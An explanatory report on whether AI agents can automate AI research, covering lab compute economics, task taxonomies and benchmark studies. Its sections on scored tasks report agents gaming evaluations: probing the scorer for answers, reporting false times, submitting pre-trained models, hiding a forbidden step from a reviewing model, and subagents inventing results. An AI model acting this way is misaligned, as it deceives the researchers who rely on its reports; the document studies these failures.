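# Automated AI research and development: whether it can be sustained, and how commercial release pressure affects it

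## What AI research and development consists of, and how labs pay for it

AI research and development is the work of turning ideas, data and computing power into new AI models. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work themselves. Labs now give a growing share of it to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Today's models therefore help to build their successors.

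Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that process can keep going and speed up on its own. Labs also compete to sell what they build, and it is unclear whether this competition brings automated research closer or delays it. Both questions are easier to follow if you know what people at a lab do day to day.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides it more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper was inspired by O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is so vague that it could cover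 almost anything an AI engineer does, so Epoch AI drew on earlier literature and brainstorming to list more than sixty narrower tasks, which it grouped into six phases. OpenAI has since sorted its agents' work by the same scheme, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

### From an idea to a released model

A lab trains a model in stages. In pre-training, the model picks up general knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In post-training, the lab trains it further on narrower material so that it follows instructions and handles particular kinds of work. Labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens behaviour that earned a good score, such as writing code that passed its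 tests. Real training is messier than this, and people write experiment code at every stage, which is one reason Epoch AI arranged its list by the steps of research.

Take an invented case. A team suspects that a model would get better at repairing software if it practised on programs that someone had broken on purpose. Somebody has to *decide* whether to pursue this, since the same people and chips could go to a dozen other ideas. A researcher then *designs* the trial: which kinds of damage to include, how small a test model will do, what result would count as a success. Engineers *build* it by writing the training code and assembling the broken programs. While the trial *runs*, someone watches for faults and gets training back on course when it goes wrong. To *analyse* the outcome, the team compares the model with a twin that never saw the exercises, and checks that it has learned to repair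 programs and not merely to fool the tests. Then they *communicate*, usually in a memo of the main findings. (Epoch AI points out that agents may have no need of the memo, if they can pass results to one another in some other way.)

One good trial on a small model doesn't settle whether an idea works, so the team repeats the cycle at larger scales, and each time someone must judge whether the recipe justifies using more chips. If the idea keeps working, the lab combines it with other successful ideas in a core training run and releases the resulting model to customers. The "run" phase continues after release because engineers have to keep the service stable. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop.

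Such an improvement often gives the lab the same ability for less computing power, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this algorithmic efficiency and defines it as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. For example, it reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the basic text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

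Much of this work may be routine. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a policy essay, starts from the premise that a great deal of AI research reduces to software engineering. Anthropic, which has an interest in the question because it sells coding agents, argues similarly that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. But Anthropic also concedes that its models still lag well behind people at choosing goals. This is a gap in research judgement, the ability to pick promising questions, recognise a dead end and tell a sound result from a weak one. In Epoch AI's scheme, the gap falls mostly under deciding and analysing.

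### Where the chips and the money go

Labs use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. A final training run produces the version of a model that the lab releases. Experiments are nearly everything that comes before it, including small trials that, according to Epoch AI, are often called "derisking runs". *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also counts less visible research spending, such as generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. As the title says, the final run accounts for less than half of R&D compute spending, so the reported cost of training a model can be far less than what the lab spent to develop it.

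Inference means running a finished model. A lab pays for inference when a customer asks its chatbot a question, and also when one of its own agents spends a night debugging an experiment. Inference used to be mainly a cost of serving customers, but it is now a research cost too.

Labs pay for research and development with money from customers and investors. Consumers buy monthly subscriptions to chatbots. Developers and businesses pay for access through a programming interface, or API, at a price per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic (2026), in its research on how people use AI, treats the Claude.ai website as its consumer channel and its API as mostly a business one. Investors provide money for chips before the chips bring in the sales they are expected to generate. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford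 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the leading companies' revenue grew at historically fast rates.

Labs spend much of this money on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its compute budget for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind's parent company owns a vast amount of hardware but also has other uses for it.

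OpenAI uses one pool of computing capacity both for research and for serving around a billion users. Chips that are answering customers' questions cannot run experiments, so a popular new model takes capacity away from research, at least until the lab gets more chips. Over a longer period the effect can reverse. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. They regard this loop as "self-evidently" under way at individual firms. Release pressure, the commercial gain from releasing models sooner, more often or more cheaply than a lab would without competitors, can therefore leave research with fewer chips this quarter and pay for far more of them next year.

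### What "automation" can mean

People mean quite different things when they say that AI is automating AI research, and much of the argument about it comes from switching between these meanings.

The smallest unit is the task. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. A rating of 4 matters most in practice. At that level AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it describes as quite subjective.

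Automating one task in a job does not automate the whole job. Anthropic illustrates the range of technical work with tasks at different levels of seniority: a beginner fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent could do the beginner's task perfectly without automating the senior one. When agents take over coding, researchers spend their time on whatever the agents cannot do, and OpenAI expects those remaining tasks to become the important bottlenecks. In the 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some participants' accounts of their work suggested that agents able to pass certain tests might automate half of their hours, but one of them stressed that the overall effect could be much larger or much smaller.

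Full automation would mean that no phase of the research needs a person, so the loss of one job does not amount to it. A lab could stop hiring programmers and still rely on a few dozen people to set its priorities. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish what AI could do from what labs let it do. They call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A lab might still keep its people after that point, because organisations adopt new methods slowly or because regulation requires it.

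Even full automation would not guarantee that progress keeps speeding up. The classic argument that it would comes from the mathematician I.J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Cunningham and colleagues say that fully automating AI research might not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, because good ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab with no human staff doubles its research effort with every new model. Its progress holds steady if each gain takes twice as much effort as the last, and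 slows down if each takes three times as much.

Agents that merely help people could make research much faster, so an intelligence explosion might, as Epoch AI remarks, "start" well before full automation, depending on how one defines it.

"Recursive self-improvement" has a strict and a broad sense, which are easily confused. Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, which is a forecast about the strict sense. In the broad sense, which is more common, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which speeds it up further. The article also applies the phrase to AI that contributes to speeding up AI research,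 and Anthropic already sees signs of this. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore refer to very different amounts of automation.

### Two yardsticks and two dates

Judging whether progress is speeding up requires a measure of capability. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's attempt to combine a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Another is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic cites a horizon of about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The 12-hour figure means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. It does not measure how long the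 model itself works.

Neither number measures how far research has been automated. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind the time horizon leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase with no clear test of success. Cunningham and colleagues use both measures but call them flawed.

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the company's goals for automating AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post summarizing the goals, Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

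The post defined neither term. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first target. It described an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has been less specific about the researcher planned for 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* interpreted it as fully autonomous, but OpenAI now describes a system that "can work under human supervision". With that description, OpenAI could meet its 2028 target and still be some way from full automation.

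That leaves two claims to judge. The first is that AI systems can take over AI research and sustain it, which depends on whether agents can supply research judgement as well as code, and whether their gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. The second is that commercial pressure changes how fast this happens. Judging that claim requires evidence of what a lab gains from an early release and what it gives up to get it.

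## Testing agents on research tasks with a measurable score

Agents are easiest to judge on research tasks that have a numerical score. People choose the problem and define success beforehand, so the score mostly reflects how well an agent builds, runs and analyses experiments. Agents now beat people on several of these tests. But similar agents can look superhuman on one test and barely useful on another, and much of the difference comes from test design.

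### The parts of a test

A test of this kind has five parts: the task, the starting code, a budget, a scorer that turns the result into a number, and a human result for comparison. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the tests in *ResearchGym* from recent papers. They started with 1,387 papers that AI conferences had singled out in 2025 and chose five, on subjects as different as reinforcement learning and text processing for materials science. From each paper's public code, they removed the new method and kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods it had improved on, which serve as the baseline. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the baseline, using one graphics chip, 12 hours and $10 of model use.

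Each of these choices affects the score. Using recent papers makes it less likely that the model saw the answer during training. A working repository saves the agent from spending hours on missing software, but it also seems to influence the agent's ideas. In more than 20 runs on one of the tasks, every method used the same basic approach under a different name. Because the original authors' method is known, the agent can try to match a human result as well as beat the baseline.

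Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on each task. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs and finished 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In the successful run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, the agent scored 0.589 on one of the two main metrics, against 0.463 for the method in the original paper. Its best score on the other main metric was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

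Giving the agent a bigger budget didn't help. Its performance levelled off after about nine hours, and when the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. In some runs the researchers also described the winning idea to the agent, but it still failed to beat the baselines, which suggests that carrying out an idea was harder for it than coming up with one. In one of these runs, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the code that was supposed to generate training data never produced any.

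OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents now. They are more useful for showing how much the choice of scale matters. ResearchGym reports an agent's score as a fraction of the original paper's score. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, below the baseline's 86.8% and the paper's 88.0%. As a fraction of the paper's score, that is 0.91, which sounds close to expert level. If the scale instead measured the agent's gain over the baseline as a fraction of the paper's gain, the same result would be about −5.

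### How much the starting code matters

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code, which trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Clark lists the average speedups in *Automating AI Research*. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times faster in November, Opus 4.6 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

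The human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed target, and Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in a week, so the result doesn't show that the model is thirteen times better than a person. The multiple also depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Anthropic says this in a footnote and warns against reading the number as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because every model started with the same code. On that measure, the multiple rose eighteenfold in less than a year.

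The results are quite different on code that people have already spent two years improving. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut that time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The contest is tiny by the labs' standards, but it resembles their work, and at least one technique invented for it, a training algorithm called Muon, is now widely used.

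METR (2026) started agents from the contest's 78th record, a run of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and one based on GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that this equals one or two typical human contributions.

### Comparing agents and people at the same cost

METR wanted a fairer way to compare agents with people than using a human score after eight hours. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, a pattern seen in two earlier tests, RE-Bench and PaperBench. A short human baseline therefore measures people at their weakest, while they are still reading the code. METR's alternative is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better value only below that budget.

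METR estimated how much human progress on the speedrun costs. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, a 9.8% improvement in total, had taken them about 142 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR also had a model estimate the effort behind the other records, then corrected those estimates upwards to match what the contributors had reported. The result was roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

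METR then let agents based on six models each spend up to $10,000 on model use and computing time, over as long as five days. For two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the final code, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. For $3,300, the Opus 4.8 agent made about as much progress as a human contributor would have for the same money. With $10,000, the contributor would have reached 4% at METR's rate, while the agent's progress had mostly flattened out.

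Running an agent a second time may add little, even if it beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can only reach the lower branches clears them quickly, and a second agent finds few apples left. The speedrun's maintainer similarly described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting, though he called GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data the "coolest one".

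The dollar figures are uncertain. If 1% of progress costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, because experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs. Agents had contributed to earlier records, so some of the easy gains may already have been made. METR tested agents working alone, so its results don't show how much a person with an agent could do.

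Newer models probably do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest that focuses on the training algorithm. The best run by Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that the company measures, about twice the 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These results are the company's own, and because they come from a different contest, they can't be converted into an expenditure horizon.

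### Agents as safety researchers

Anthropic has also tested whether agents can find new methods in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One open problem in the field is how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without learning the mistakes.

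Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the stronger model would score if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

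The study's main results are the best PGR scores reached by people and by agents. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven, because the agents were free to invent new methods. They also worked a combined 800 hours, more than twice the total for two people working nonstop for a week.

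People also helped by giving each agent a different research direction. Without these directions, the agents crowded into a few approaches and progressed more slowly. The directions could be vague. In early trials, results got worse when Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps.

It's less clear how well the discoveries generalize. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top-performing methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked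 with.

In August 2026, a stricter study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed that weakness. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip.

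Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, combining the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score 40%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and kept one further benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents.

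The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held up in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the broader scoring seems to have mattered.

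Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt at a more realistic scale, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to be trained. Training on only about 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the released version. They measured only the same ten problems, so the results don't show that the model was well aligned overall.

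The comparison with humans is again weak. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates the winner's performance, and they decline to call this a direct comparison. Anthropic's public summary is less careful and sets the 85% of the deception gap closed by agents beside 20% for human researchers. The price difference is real but incomplete, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding chips, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

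### Scoring well without doing the work

An agent working towards a score may raise it in ways unrelated to the aim of the research. The weak-to-strong study found several examples. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score highest.

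One exploit used the scorer to find correct answers. An agent would change its answer to only one test question and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the exploits, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. A conventional test on unfamiliar data missed some of the shortcuts because they worked on that data too.

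METR ran into the same problem on NanoGPT. In early versions, agents tried to report false times or submit a model they had already trained. METR then measured the time and accuracy itself and checked that each model started untrained. Even then, some of the agents' gains came from changes tuned so closely to the exact target that the maintainer would have rejected them.

An agent can also do well because it remembers the answer. METR had first started its agents from a record set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR did not count those runs as evidence. For the later record, it questioned the models and found no sign that they knew of subsequent entries. It could not determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models on the contest itself.

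Tighter supervision seems to reduce cheating. In the August study, a second model read every method's code before training, and each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any result. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a forbidden step from the reviewing model. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since some may have gone undetected.

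### Tests that are running out of room

A benchmark also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. By Clark's account, the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. At that level, the remaining failures may be due to errors in the test, and a better model can score only slightly higher.

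Agents still had room to improve on PostTrainBench in April 2026, when the best scored 25–28%, against 51% for the human baseline. The agents train small open models to do better on standard tests, and the baseline is the finished versions that the models' own developers released. That is a much tougher standard than a few hours of one researcher's work.

METR's time horizon was meant to avoid the ceiling on percentage scores by measuring the length of task a model can manage. It worked well for several years. Clark puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, around 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

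The method needs tasks that are long enough for models to fail. METR measures the length of each task by timing people on it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources for the tasks: machine-learning research problems, harder software engineering and short computer chores. Each model attempts each task about eight times. If a model succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is greater than theirs, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

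*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counts only 14 tasks in METR's earlier collection that take one to four hours, the range that the leading models passed through in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a lab could raise its models' measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since moved to a larger collection, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Even with that collection, METR would say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks.

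Cheating now makes the estimate even less certain. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The earlier trend is still good evidence of rapid improvement up to early 2026, but it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

### What a high score supports

A high score supports the claim that agents can try far more ideas than a person could, and will often find a better answer within days, when someone has defined the goal numerically and trials are quick and cheap to score. This claim is strongest when the gain also appears on a hidden benchmark and in a larger model, as it did for the alignment failures.

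It is unclear how much of a lab's research fits that description. METR expects that some of it does, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. A change to the way a lab trains its largest models is much harder to check, because the lab may not know whether it works until it has spent millions of dollars on computing power. Many other parts of research have no agreed measure, and agents do much worse on questions that come without a score. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI systems may improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not others, in which case the slower kinds would hold back the whole process.

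Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect the main difficulty to shift from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents could work towards without exploiting them. If they are right, people would still have an important job, but a smaller one than today.

An expenditure horizon exists because an agent's progress currently flattens out sooner than a person's. If agents kept improving at the human rate however much a lab spent on them, there would be no budget at which the person became better value. METR says that if this held across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many current definitions.

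## Testing agents on open-ended research questions

Agents do best on tests where someone has already chosen the problem and the way to measure success. In open-ended research, making those choices is a large part of the work, and no program can score them reliably, so people have to grade the result.

Researchers have tested agents on open-ended research questions in three ways. Some teams send AI-written papers to peer review, and others ask experts to rate AI-generated ideas. In the newest method, the shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question from an unpublished study, and the researchers who conducted that study grade the agent's paper.

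### Sending AI-written papers to peer review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities that tries to cover the whole research process. The system proposes ideas within a chosen field and drops those too close to published work. It then writes the code and tries many variants of each experiment, carrying the best one into the next stage. Finally, it drafts a paper and reviews it.

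The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew the paper, as planned regardless of the outcome. The other two papers fell short of the standard for acceptance.

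A workshop has a lower standard for acceptance than the conference that hosts it. This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Its organizers also specifically wanted interesting negative results, which the accepted paper reported. The team itself thought that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

People also chose what to submit, picking the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct, but they didn't edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but among many others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair defence of the papers, but the one-in-three success rate is for a hand-picked sample. The rate for everything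 the system wrote was probably much lower.

Peer review is also a noisy test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who devised the shadow evaluation, cite two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Since generating a paper costs little, a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances.

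*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids that problem by reporting failures too. Trehan and Chopra built a simple chain of six agents, mostly on 2025 models from Google and Anthropic, and pursued four ideas after asking researchers in each field whether they were any good. Three of the four projects failed. In one of these, the training run hit a time limit with 1% of its steps complete, and the agent rewrote the program around a simpler standard method. The new code was faster but no longer tested the idea.

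The fourth project produced a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer called it a borderline accept. One of the three AI reviewers gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses. Even with this paper, people had edited the draft, partly to tone down its claims.

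### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

Agents could still be valuable if they supplied good ideas and left people to do the rest. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared an AI agent's research proposals with those of 49 researchers in natural language processing, who wrote one each. The agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 candidates on each of seven topics and ranked them. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing where they came from. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ones averaged 4.84.

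The human proposals weren't the researchers' best work. Most had come up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The experts agreed with one another little more often than chance. Only about 200 of every 4,000 candidates the agent generated were distinct.

A proposal can sound original and still fail when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the proposals to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and writing it up. A new group of experts then rated the finished projects, again without knowing the source of the idea. These are the average scores out of 10:

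| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead could be chance. The steeper fall in the AI scores is statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas that current models produce. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust any claim about AI creativity that is based on ratings of untested proposals.

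### How a shadow evaluation works

A shadow evaluation tests an agent on a whole research project, from the first hypothesis to the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues found two teams with papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026. The papers weren't public, so an agent couldn't have seen them in training or looked them up. Each team wrote a central question from its paper without hinting at promising approaches. An agent worked on each question, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the result using a conference review form.

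One question was whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by adjusting the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differs from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when the change hurt accuracy but not when it was harmless, without access to the correct answers.

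The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate allowance for graphics chips and full web access. They could also get feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

Both authors rejected the papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. Yet the authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. One also thought a side result was somewhat significant, that a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved model without its bad behaviour.

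The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem themselves. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating, unlike in the scored tasks. The personality agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and reported that the result overturned the paper's main claim. Some subagents invented or misstated results, but the main agent caught all five cases that the researchers found.

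### Where the agents went wrong

The logs show five recurring failures. The first is poor judgement about evidence. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could score well by repeating vocabulary from its training text. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work.

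The AI reviewers spotted many of these problems, but the agents didn't respond creatively. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "Weak Reject" each time. It mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats rather than redesigning the experiments or reframing the question. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed the same pattern in its hypotheses, which "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

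The agents also did not start over when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The test may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

The agents also managed time and money badly. The personality agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

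Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the NeurIPS limit of nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid credit it had for the best outside reviewing tool.

Better software could probably enforce a page limit or stop an agent from finishing early. To see how much this would help, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, the program gave it a fresh review and had it continue. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test its best candidate at a larger scale. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied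 almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and add that several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They released the reviews, along with logs and other material from the runs, so that others can check their work. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had simply stuck to an early conclusion.

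A software fault also disrupted the test, forcing one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Each time, the agent lost some of its working memory. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research.

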